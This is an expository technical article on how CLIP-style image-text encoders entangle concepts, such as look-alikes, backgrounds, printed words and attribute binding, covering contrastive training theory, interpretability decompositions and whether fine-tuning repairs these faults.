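# Entangled concepts in CLIP-style image-text encoders, and whether fine-tuning repairs them

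## How CLIP-style encoders work and what it means for two concepts to be entangled

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors in a shared space. OpenAI released it in January 2021, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) describes it. One network takes an image, the other takes a caption, and training pushes their outputs close together when the caption belongs to the image. Many groups have since built models with the same design, and these are all CLIP-style encoders. Photo search tools use them to find images that match a typed description. Classifiers use them to sort images into categories without labelled examples, and many chatbots use the image network from such a pair to process images.

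An encoder turns each image or text into a single vector, called its embedding. A search tool that compares only embeddings can't distinguish concepts that the embeddings mix together. Two concepts are entangled when the encoder ties them together even though they mean different things. For example, a picture of a woodland bird might score highly for "a seabird" because the sea is behind it. Researchers have documented entanglement in several ways and have tried to repair it, often with a small amount of extra training. It is less clear whether these repairs separate the concepts or only hide the error on pictures like the ones used in the repair.

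### Two encoders and one score

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original). The image encoder produces a vector v for each picture and the text encoder a vector t for each caption, and both get rescaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is then their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. A batch yields an N-by-N table of these scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal, and the contrastive loss rewards a high diagonal:

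$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s\,v_j\cdot t_i}}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for picture i out of the whole batch, and the second how well it picks the right picture for caption i. The scale s is learned, and its reciprocal is called the temperature. Radford and colleagues capped s at 100. At that value, a lead of only 0.02 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds of one caption over another by e², or about seven, so small differences between embeddings can decide which caption the model picks. Entanglement is possible because the model can use any feature that helps tell the batch's captions apart, and the formula doesn't refer to objects, colours or backgrounds.

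SigLIP, a later family from Google, changes the loss. It treats every cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question. In the notation above, the formula that *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) gives for it becomes

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s\,v_i\cdot t_j+b)\big)$$

where z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, b is a learned offset, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This avoids the costly sums over the batch. The embeddings and the matching score work as before.

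After training, the same score can also classify pictures. To sort pictures into dogs, cats and horses, a user writes one sentence per class from a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and assigns each picture to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled pictures. Comparing the picture's embedding with text embeddings is one example of a read-out, the step that turns an embedding into an answer.

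### Inside the image encoder

Most CLIP-style image encoders are vision transformers. ViT-L/14, a model common in this literature, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a token, a vector of 1,024 numbers. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and serves as a running summary of the picture. The tokens then pass through 24 layers.

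The attention step moves information between tokens. ViT-L/14 has 16 attention heads per layer. Each head computes a weight for every patch, passes the patches' contents through its own matrix, and adds the weighted result to the class token. It updates the patch tokens in the same way. The second step, a small network called an MLP, works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the token and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the response. After the last layer, a final matrix P projects the class token into the space that images share with text.

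Both steps only ever add to what is already there, so the embedding is a sum of contributions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it out, leaving aside a normalisation term:

$$\text{embedding}=P z_0+\sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{\text{tokens}} c_{i,l,h}+\sum_{\text{layers}} m_l$$

Here z₀ is the class token before the first layer, c is what head h in layer l adds to the class token from token i, and m is what the MLP in layer l adds to it, all after projection by P. Every term lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so one can compare a single head's contribution with any caption. Gandelsman and colleagues made this comparison for the last four layers of ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on public data. Some heads had recognisable specialities.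 The phrases that best described one head's output were all colours, and other heads specialised in letters of the alphabet, shapes, numbers or places.

They also replaced everything that the MLPs add directly to the output with its average over many pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand object classes, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. The MLP neurons also affect the output indirectly, by changing the tokens that later attention heads process. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured this indirect effect in OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures, and most of its effect lay along a single direction in the shared space. The words that described this direction were often unrelated to each other. For example, one neuron could stand for both ships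 and cars.

### Four forms of entanglement

Two concepts are entangled when they differ in meaning but share part of their representation, and evidence for one raises the score of the other. The neuron for ships and cars is an example. Up to rescaling, an image's score for the caption "a car" is the sum of each component's dot product with that caption's embedding. If a component responds to ships and has a positive dot product with "a car", a ship in the picture raises the score for cars. If the shared part adds 0.02 to the cosine similarity, the arithmetic above implies that the odds of "car" against a label the shared part does not affect go up about sevenfold.

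Some sharing between concepts is appropriate. For example, the embedding of a wolf should be close to that of a dog. Entanglement is therefore a matter of degree, and it is harmful when what the concepts share outweighs what distinguishes them.

The simplest case of entanglement is two things that look alike. A coiled garden hose on a lawn has much the same outline and sheen as a snake, so an encoder that relies on those features will give the two pictures nearly identical embeddings. The details that distinguish them, a nozzle or a head, occupy only a few image patches.

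Encoders also associate objects with their usual backgrounds. The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images in which some land birds appear over water and some water birds appear among trees. The classifier only has to decide which of the two kinds of bird is shown. Habitat is a spurious correlation here because it matches the label in most photographs but does not define it. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) reports that OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 73.5% of the images correctly overall but only 47.9% in its worst group, where guessing would get 50%. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, usually one in which the background is misleading. A general bias towards one label could explain part of the shortfall, but backgrounds clearly matter, since accuracy rises when researchers suppress the model components that respond to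 them.

A third kind of tie links an object to a written word. If someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP ranks "iPod" above "apple". Misclassification caused by a word in the scene is called a typographic attack, although shop signs and printed T-shirts can cause it without an attacker. The encoder recognizes the word correctly but confuses an object's written name with the object itself.

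In one form of entanglement, the encoder does not reliably represent which attribute belongs to which object, a task called attribute binding. For example, a scene with a black dog and a white cat and a scene with a white dog and a black cat have captions with the same words and pictures with the same colours and animals. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate a common finding, that CLIP-style encoders often behave as if a caption were an unordered bag of words. This form fits the general definition a little awkwardly, because no single concept stands in for another. The two scenes have nearly the same representation, and the small difference between them does not reliably record which colour goes with which animal.

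### Representation failure and read-out failure

A picture can get the wrong label because of a representation failure or a read-out failure. In a representation failure, the embedding does not separate the concepts, so no later step can recover the difference. In a read-out failure, the embedding separates them, but the comparison with text does not pick up the difference.

For a choice between two classes A and B this distinction has an exact form. Zero-shot classification picks A whenever

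$$v\cdot(t_A-t_B)>0$$

The text comparison is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. A linear probe has the same form, w·v + b > 0, but its weights w and offset b are learned from labelled pictures while the encoder stays frozen (unchanged). If a probe can tell hoses from snakes and the text comparison cannot, the embedding contains the information, but t_A − t_B points in the wrong direction. If the probe also fails, a representation failure is the more likely explanation, though a more flexible classifier might still separate the two with a curved boundary.

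In the original CLIP paper, zero-shot accuracy on most datasets was 10 to 25 points below that of a linear probe on the same features. This gap is better read as an upper limit on read-out failure, because the probe learns from labelled pictures from the same dataset it is tested on and can pick up that dataset's quirks, including its backgrounds.

Attribute binding shows how slippery the distinction can get. Miranda and colleagues built a test from synthetic scenes of simple solids, with 1,000 examples each for colour, size, material and quantity. An example has two images and two captions that differ only in a swap, and a model passes only if it matches every image to its caption and every caption to its image. With the usual cosine similarity between whole-image and whole-caption embeddings, frozen CLIP scored 1.4 out of 100, SigLIP 2 scored 4.5, and the Perception Encoder, a recent model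 of the same type, scored 8.5. They then changed only the read-out:

1. Cut the image into many overlapping crops.
2. Split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
3. Encode every crop and every phrase, and find the best-matching crop for each phrase.
4. Average those best scores.

CLIP's score rose to 24.9, SigLIP 2's to 47.6, and the largest SigLIP 2 model's to 56.4, all without changing any weights. Miranda and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the matching step than in the representations.

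The results by category call for some caution because four unrelated random scores would pass this test one time in six, or about 17 in 100. On colour swaps the new read-out scored far above that, between 76.5 and 97.4. On size and quantity no model scored above about 20, and several stayed below 10, so there is no good evidence that the encoders held that information. Starting scores well below 17 suggest that something other than the pairing drives the results, such as a preference for one caption regardless of the image.

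A second difficulty is that each crop gets its own embedding. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen encoder can keep "red" and "cube" together when the cube fills most of the frame, but not that the single embedding of the whole scene retains the pairing. Another result from the same paper suggests that it may not. A small transformer trained on the frozen patch and token vectors did much better on the swaps, while the same transformer trained on the whole-image and whole-caption embeddings brought no improvement. The pairing seems to get lost when the encoder compresses many patches into one vector. This looks more like a representation failure if "the embedding" means that single vector, but it is a read-out failure if the patch vectors count as the representation.

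### Sparse autoencoders, LoRA, and two kinds of repair

A linear probe only finds concepts that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions d and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them:

$$v\approx d_0+\sum_k f_k\,d_k,\qquad f_k\ge 0,\ \text{most } f_k=0$$

The researcher looks at the pictures for which a given f is large and names the feature accordingly. If one feature responds both to apples and to the printed word "apple", the researcher can see directly what the two concepts share. Gentile and colleagues summarise the method's known weaknesses. SAEs trained on similar data can learn quite different dictionaries. A feature that seems to stand for one concept may also fail to activate on some examples of it, because a narrower feature activates instead. So the absence of a shared feature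 is weak evidence that two concepts are separate.

Repairs mostly work by further training, and the cheapest common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes an original weight matrix W and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

Full fine-tuning of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix in an attention layer of ViT-L/14 would adjust all 1,048,576 of its entries. With rank 8, B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024, which makes 16,384 trainable numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. However, the correction can then depend on only eight directions in the layer's input and change its output along only eight directions.

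Eight directions could be enough to separate two concepts. Suppose both concepts reach this layer along a single shared direction u of length one. Replacing W with W − (Wu)uᵀ makes the layer ignore u, and this change is a LoRA update of rank one. So low rank alone does not prevent a real separation, at least in this idealised case. But training rewards only lower error on the repair data, and there may be easier ways to achieve that. If all the misleading labels in that data are black print on white paper, an update that detects white paper and subtracts a little from the score will work just as well, while the two concepts still share u.

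A repair corrects an entanglement if the concepts no longer share the component that caused the confusion, so the improvement holds on new kinds of input. It masks the entanglement if the shared component remains and the repair cancels its effect only on inputs like those it was trained on. Both kinds of repair can improve accuracy on pictures similar to the training data, so distinguishing them requires testing on unfamiliar inputs or examining the components.

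Gentile and colleagues offer an early hint about which to expect. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets and birds, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and compared the main output directions of the heads in the last four layers before and after. These directions barely changed under either method. This is only a hint because none of the three datasets required the model to separate concepts.

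### Which encoders are in use in 2026

SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) is probably the leading successor to CLIP, and comes in four sizes. It keeps the sigmoid loss and adds losses for a decoder that learns to write captions and locate objects. In the last fifth of training, further losses make the encoder predict hidden patches and match a partial view to the whole picture. It was trained on 10 billion images. The large model reaches 82.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP of about the same size. Its lead is wider on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, at 83.0% against 69.9%. That would fit with a weaker tie between objects and their usual settings, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish this.

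New systems have largely switched to such models. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) pairs SigLIP 2 with Qwen3 language models. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attached 70 vision encoders to three small language models, and the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families consistently ranked highest. The 70 encoders included 15 versions of SigLIP 2 and one version of OpenAI's CLIP. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends the same approach to video and sound.

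Some production models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, now feed pixels straight to the language model without a separate image encoder. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured what an encoder contributes in small models of their own. With a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, seeing the image raised accuracy on the digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, seeing the image added only 2 to 3 points. Most of the encoder's advantage came from capturing how the image is arranged, especially from reading text. Because reading text is useful, developers have little reason to train this skill away, even though it also lets a written word compete with the object it is stuck to.

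Most published tests of entanglement used older encoders, either OpenAI's CLIP or OpenCLIP. These are not fully independent, since *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion pairs of LAION-2B, the dataset behind many OpenCLIP models. Even in March 2026, Gentile and colleagues analysed an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, and the repair work in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) included two OpenAI models alongside SigLIP. Methods also do not always transfer directly between encoders. The sum of contributions above needs reworking for SigLIP, which has no class token and pools its patches through an extra attention layer at the end.

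The older findings seem to apply to newer encoders for some weaknesses but not others. *TRACE* (2026) tested how well encoders match abstract silhouettes to descriptions. OpenCLIP models got about 15% right and OpenAI's did about as badly, while SigLIP did far better, possibly because of its loss, its smaller patches or its data. On attribute binding, however, SigLIP 2 with ordinary cosine similarity failed almost as completely as the 2021 CLIP when tested on the swapped scenes of Miranda and colleagues.

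## What theory says about why the training objective allows entanglement

SigLIP 2 and the original CLIP both fail on swapped colours, and two shared design choices might explain why. Both learn by telling apart the image-text pairs in the same batch, so small batches limit which distinctions the encoders have to learn. Both also compare a single vector for the image with a single vector for the caption, which may limit what the encoders could do however they were trained.

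### Competition within a batch

The loss determines how each training step moves a picture's embedding. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, the first logarithm in CLIP's loss pushes v_i in the direction

$$s\Big(t_i-\sum_j p_{ij}\,t_j\Big)$$

where p_ij is the share of probability that the model currently gives to caption j for picture i. The picture moves towards its own caption and away from the others, and the captions that score highest push hardest. Suppose a picture of a garden hose scores equally well for "a garden hose" and "a snake". If both captions are in the batch, each gets about half the probability, and the push is along t_hose − t_snake, the direction that zero-shot classification uses to choose between them. If the batch has no snake caption, the sum has no term for snakes. SigLIP's loss also scores only pairs within the batch, so the same holds there.

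Two rare concepts seldom appear in the same training batch. Suppose hoses and snakes each appear in one caption per million, independently of each other. A batch of 32,768 pairs then has about a 3.2% chance of containing a hose and the same chance of containing a snake, so about one batch in a thousand contains both. One pass over 400 million pairs takes about 12,200 batches, of which about 13 contain both. In that pass, the 400 or so hose pictures are compared with about 13 million wrong captions, only about 13 of which are about snakes. Two concepts that each appear in one caption per thousand would both be present in practically every batch.

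The training loss does little to directly separate hoses from snakes, but it doesn't force the encoder to confuse them. The encoder may learn to detect heads and nozzles from other comparisons, and those features would then separate the two.

Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, proved a version of this point for vectors that can move freely instead of being produced by an encoder. With at most one more item than there are dimensions, the full loss is lowest when all items are equally far apart. Training on batches reaches the same arrangement if it uses every possible batch, but generally not if some are missing. For example, four items in three dimensions should form a regular tetrahedron, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two. If training uses only some of the six possible batches of two, the four items may not all point away from each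 other. Real training covers a tiny fraction of the possible batches, and two given examples from CLIP's data would appear in the same batch about once in 12,000 passes. Unlike free vectors, however, a real encoder can apply what it learns from one example to another.

Training batches help even less with attribute binding. To learn it from direct competition, the model needs a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere in the same batch. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that such hard negatives, wrong captions that differ only slightly from the right one, are rare in training batches. *No Hard Negatives Required* points out that long captions make binding even less necessary, because their unordered words are usually enough to pick out the right picture. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is more likely to require binding,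 since other pictures in the batch may well contain a couch and something red. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that, at web scale, the loss gives almost no reward for correct binding and almost no penalty for reversed binding.

### Why added vectors cannot bind

An encoder that satisfies this loss with a bag of words could represent a scene by adding up one vector for each word. The two scenes would then have the same embedding:

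$$\text{red}+\text{cube}+\text{blue}+\text{sphere}=\text{blue}+\text{cube}+\text{red}+\text{sphere}$$

This would be a representation failure that no read-out could undo.

Adding vectors for whole objects can lose information too. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) encoded each object in a scene as its own phrase, such as "large red rubber sphere". Single phrases retrieved objects with the right attributes almost perfectly. But when a scene's phrases were averaged into one query, the right image appeared in the top ten in 9.4% of searches, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP. The test did not swap colours between objects, so the drop shows a loss of detail about objects in general.

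A sum can preserve binding if it includes something for each pairing. Let b stand for such a vector, so that a red cube becomes red + cube + b(red cube). Swapping the colours now changes the total by

$$b_{\text{red cube}}+b_{\text{blue sphere}}-b_{\text{blue cube}}-b_{\text{red sphere}}$$

which is generally not zero. The drawback is the number of vectors. Ten colours and a thousand objects need 1,010 vectors on their own, and their pairings need another 10,000.

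### The 2025 impossibility result

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no CLIP-style space can bind attributes while also doing basic recognition. Their setting is meant to be easy for the encoder. The embeddings are unit vectors in N dimensions, and there are at most N object concepts, none of which overlap in meaning. Each concept has one representative picture and one text. The encoders are assumed to be perfect, in the sense that they put every picture and text in an ideal position if one exists. Write i(x) for the embedding of a picture of x, t(x) for that of its text, and x_a for object x with attribute a. An ideal space then has to meet four conditions:

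- **Recognition.** A picture of x, alone or with y, is closer to the text for x than to the text for an absent object. Two pictures of x with different attributes are closer to each other than to a picture of another object.
- **Binding.** A picture of x_a is closer to the text for a than a picture of x_b is, and the embeddings of (x_a, y_b) and (x_b, y_a) differ.
- **Space.** Embeddings reflect where objects are and how they are arranged.
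- **Negation.** "Not x" is far from x, and "not x" and "not y" are closer to each other than "x" and "y" are.

The theorem is that a space which meets the recognition condition can't meet any of the others. For binding, the proof has three steps:

1. Place the picture of x and y where its similarity to x and y, minus its similarity to all other objects, is as large as possible. The vectors for all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, so the best position is along i(x) + i(y).
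2. Write a picture of x_a as (1−δ)i(x) + p t(a), which is mostly the object plus a small step towards the attribute. If a is equally related to both objects, p is the same for x and y.
3. Combine the two. Up to rescaling, both pairings give (1−δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b), where q is the step for attribute b.

This result is the same problem as the red cube and blue sphere, but derived from assumptions about an ideal space. According to the argument about negation, the vector for "not x" must be the exact opposite of the vector for x. Reversing two vectors leaves their cosine unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are no closer together than "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures fit both negations.

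The argument is weakest at step 1, which requires the best possible value of a particular sum, while the recognition condition only requires the right objects to score higher than the wrong ones. A small example shows that this difference matters. Suppose there are three objects and two colours, and each object, each colour and each of the six pairings has its own perpendicular axis, 11 in all. A scene's embedding is the sum of its objects with weight 1, its colours with weight 0.3 and its pairings with weight 0.15, rescaled to length one. Each full caption has the same vector as its scene, and single words lie on their own axes. This space satisfies every inequality in the recognition and binding conditions. Two scenes that differ only by swapped colours have a cosine of 0.98, so the right caption leads by 0.02, which at CLIP's maximum scale gives it odds of about seven to one.

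So the impossibility comes from the additive form of steps 1 and 2, which unit vectors and cosine similarity don't require. Kang and colleagues relaxed step 2 by adding random noise, and in their simulations the swapped scenes still had a cosine similarity of about 1. But random noise carries no information about which colour goes with which object, whereas a trained encoder could deviate from the additive form in a way that encodes it.

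Their proposed fix replaces the comparison of single vectors with a 30 by 197 table of cosine similarities between every text token and every image patch, computed with CLIP frozen. It then replaces the row for each word such as "above" or "not" with a fixed random pattern specific to that word. A two-layer convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 samples, turns the table into a score. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and training on photographs, accuracy on a test of natural object colours rose from 63.1% to 95.7%, where chance is 50%. On CLEVR-bind, a binding test with synthetic solids, it rose from 20.2% to only 39.9%, where chance is 25%. Accuracy at naming flower species fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. Like the crop-based read-out of Miranda and colleagues, the fix shows that the usual score misses useful information, but it does not show that a single vector could never hold that information.

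### Later results on what one vector can hold

Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that CLIP's design can approximate any joint distribution of two kinds of data, such as images and text, as closely as desired. This holds even with unit-length embeddings, provided the temperature is learned. If the data match an image of a red cube and a blue sphere with the correct caption and not with one that swaps the colors, some pair of encoders can therefore reflect that. The guarantee must allow the embedding dimension to grow, because a table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. The proof also doesn't establish whether training finds these encoders.

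*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* argues that any rigorous account of the failure has to be conditional, and that what matters is how natural and checkable the condition is. One of its own conditions is that two swapped captions should both be close to some neutral caption that mentions no pairing, as a sensible measure of similarity would demand. If they are within δ of it, the binding margin, the lead of the right caption over the swapped one, is at most

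$$2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

If "within δ" means a cosine of at least 1 − δ, each caption is at most √(2δ) from the neutral one, so the two captions are at most 2√(2δ) apart. Their scores against any unit vector can differ by no more than that distance. This limit is loose in practice. A δ of 0.01 still allows a lead of 0.28, and δ would have to fall to 0.00005 to lower the limit to 0.02. The same paper gives a stricter limit for codes that build nested descriptions recursively, where the margin shrinks by a constant factor with each level of nesting.

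*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) also concludes that one space can support recognising both concepts and whole objects. It attributes the failures in matching images with text to the complexity of how concepts combine into objects. This fits *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), which found binding information within real image and text embeddings. So the strong version of the impossibility result looks wrong, though its additive model may still roughly describe what training tends to produce.

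### More concepts than dimensions

Kang and colleagues assumed that there are no more object concepts than embedding dimensions. Real encoders have far more concepts than that, and CLIP's embeddings have only 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16 and 768 in ViT-L/14. An encoder can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because any one picture contains only a few of the concepts, so most of the possible interference never occurs.

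In d dimensions, at most d + 1 vectors can all have negative cosines with each other, and at most 2d can all have cosines of zero or less. So among any 1,025 concept directions in a 512-dimensional space, at least two have a positive cosine, which makes them slightly entangled. Cho and colleagues described the best arrangement for up to d + 1 items, and for exactly 2d items under a symmetry assumption. They left open the other cases, which are the ones that matter for a real vocabulary.

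Even small overlaps can matter. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.044. If a picture's embedding has a component of 0.5 along one of them, the other's score changes by 0.022, which at CLIP's maximum scale changes its odds about ninefold. Training can improve on random placement by separating concepts that often compete. The loss penalizes overlap much less between concepts that rarely share a batch, so the worst overlaps should be among those pairs. Inside the network, superposition would predict neurons that respond to unrelated things, like the one for ships and cars.

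Superposition may also make new combinations harder to handle. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives linearity and orthogonality as necessary conditions for a model to handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. At most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 512 dimensions, so an encoder with a large vocabulary of concepts can meet the orthogonality condition only approximately.

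### What captions leave out and what they bundle together

Even with plenty of dimensions, the encoder has to learn from captions which details belong together. *SmartCLIP* (Xie et al., 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong, using a picture of a teddy bear on a chair with a pen. If one short caption mentions the bear and the pen, and another the bear and the chair, training pulls the same image vector towards both. This favours the bear, which both captions mention, and may lose the pen and the chair. If a long caption mentions all three, the encoder can learn them as a bundle without representing the pen separately.

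Their results give some support to the second point. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-L/14 on about a million image-text pairs with long captions raised the share of text-to-image searches that ranked the right image first from 84.0% to 95.4% on similar captions. On short captions from COCO, a standard photo dataset, that share fell from 35.4% to 23.1%. Bundled concepts would explain the drop, but so would the change in caption style.

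SmartCLIP treats each caption as a partial view of the picture. If z is the full list of a picture's features, a caption carries only

$$z_T=z\odot m$$

where m is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps the features the caption mentions, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A small network predicts the mask from the caption, and training matches the caption to the masked image vector while keeping the mask as small as possible. Xie and colleagues prove that the optimum recovers the block of features behind any union or intersection of masks. The bear can therefore be isolated as the overlap between "bear and pen" and "bear and chair", even if no caption mentions a bear alone.

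The theorem assumes that the processes that produce images and text are smooth and reversible, and that captions vary enough that every mask can occur with every combination of features. If every caption that mentions a bear also mentions a pen, no intersection isolates the bear, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two will be separated. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on captions can fail when some images have few of them. In practice, the method raised the short-caption search score to 48.5%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.5%. Better search is consistent with separated concepts but doesn't test for them directly.

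### Whether image-to-image distances are left free

CLIP's loss compares images only with text. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that this leaves the distances between images poorly calibrated, a problem called intra-modal misalignment. The usual geometric argument is that two cat pictures can be equally far from the text "cat" and still be close together or far apart, so the text doesn't seem to determine the distance between them. If so, two pictures could end up close together for no good reason.

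Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that a picture is tied to many texts at once. In d dimensions, take d captions whose vectors are linearly independent and stack them as the rows of a matrix T. If S holds their similarities to all the images, and X holds the image vectors as its rows, then

$$S=TX^\top,\qquad X^\top=T^{-1}S$$

The scores determine the image vectors and all the similarities between images. The supplement to their paper shows that this is true even when the caption vectors are unknown. Because every image vector has length one, each image supplies an equation, and there are d(d+1)/2 unknowns. For 512 dimensions that is 131,328, far fewer than the number of training images.

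The algebra shows that the distances between images cannot vary freely once all the image-text scores are fixed, but it does not show that training gets those scores right. If the hose picture and the snake picture have nearly the same score for every caption, the two images must also be close together, so the entanglement appears in both the scores and the image distances. If the caption vectors lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, small errors in the scores can become large errors in the image vectors recovered from them.

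Herzog and Wang's experiments weaken the other evidence for misalignment. On a simple set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP's retrieval score was 99.3 out of 100 when searching with text but 87.1 when searching with an image. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are trained on images alone, scored lower still, at 81.8 and 84.3. A cat picture can reasonably resemble a dog picture in its pose, lighting or background. Restricting the comparison to the directions along which class names vary most raised the average score of CLIP ViT-L/14 over 13 datasets from 53.7 to 61.3, but made CLIP slightly worse at matching driving scenes by weather or time of day. Herzog and Wang say that their experiments do not strictly disprove misalignment, but the experiments do show that diagnosing a fault requires knowing what the pictures have in common, not just that their embeddings are similar.

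### From general limits to particular encoders

These results set limits under stated assumptions, and they suggest looking for entanglement in rare concepts that seldom compete, details that captions always mention together, and scenes that differ only in their pairings. They don't show which concepts a given encoder confuses, since that depends on its data and on the solution training reached. Measuring the overall shape of an encoder's embedding space doesn't identify them either. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared standard geometric measures with performance on a synthetic binding task across 26 vision encoders and found no significant correlation.

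## Tests with matched images: look-alikes, near-identical embeddings and misleading backgrounds

Theory and geometry don't identify which concepts a given encoder confuses, so researchers test for them directly by comparing pictures that match in most respects and differ in one. If a model gives a toy snake and a live snake the same label, it confuses the two, but the test can't show whether the fault lies in the image embedding, the text embedding or the comparison between them. To locate the fault, researchers have to hold part of the system fixed and change the rest.

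### Real objects and look-alikes

In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025), Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld tested whether CLIP can tell an object from something that only resembles it. They collected RoLA (Real or LookAlike), a set of about 1,200 images in 16 categories, of which 12 are animals and the others are bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. About 500 images show real animals or objects, and about 700 show toys, statues, drawings and pareidolia (chance resemblances in random patterns).

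The first test used ordinary zero-shot classification with CLIP ViT-B/32 and two prompts per category, one for the real object and one for the look-alike. The best pair, "A photo of a real {object}" and "An image of an object that looks like a {object}", classified 81% of the images correctly. With "A photo of a {object} pareidolia" as the look-alike prompt, accuracy fell to 59%, about what one would get by calling every image a look-alike.

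They then looked for the same distinction in the image embeddings alone. For each category k, they subtracted the average embedding of the real images from the average embedding of the look-alikes, which gives a difference vector d_k. To classify the snakes, they averaged the difference vectors of the other 15 categories:

$$\hat d^{(-k)}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j\neq k} d_j$$

This is a leave-one-out direction, so the one that sorts snakes is computed without any pictures of snakes, real or fake. An image counts as a look-alike if its dot product with the direction is above a threshold. This rule uses no text, and it was right 87.8% of the time. Whatever separates toy dogs from dogs in the embedding also largely separates toy snakes from snakes. The frozen embedding therefore contains much of the distinction, but the prompts don't capture all of it, so the problem is at least partly a read-out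 failure.

Combining the two worked better still. Cohen and colleagues moved each prompt's embedding p along the direction by a step size α:

$$\tilde p=(1-\alpha)\,p\pm\alpha\,\hat d^{(-k)}$$

The sign is plus for the look-alike prompt and minus for the real one. Classification with the shifted pair then depends on the image's dot product with

$$(1-\alpha)(p_{\text{look-alike}}-p_{\text{real}})+2\alpha\,\hat d^{(-k)}$$

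so the shift blends a direction that comes from text with one that comes from images. The best pair of prompts rose from 81% to 89%, and a much weaker pair rose from 61% to 94%. A single shifted prompt with a threshold reached about 95%, with α at about 0.75, so most of the weight was on the image direction.

These top figures are probably a little optimistic. The 87.8% comes from the best of several thresholds (0.22), and each pair of prompts uses the step size that scored best. Picking the best step can never lower accuracy, since a step of zero leaves the prompts unchanged. But all twelve pairs gained between 8 and 33 points, which is more than this choice alone would produce.

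It is less clear what the direction represents. Toys, statues and drawings differ from live animals in surface and often in surroundings, and a direction that detects plastic and pencil lines would do well on RoLA. Cohen and colleagues varied material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting to limit such cues. But they break down their results by category, not by kind of look-alike, so it is hard to know how well the direction would handle a coiled hose that resembles a snake by accident.

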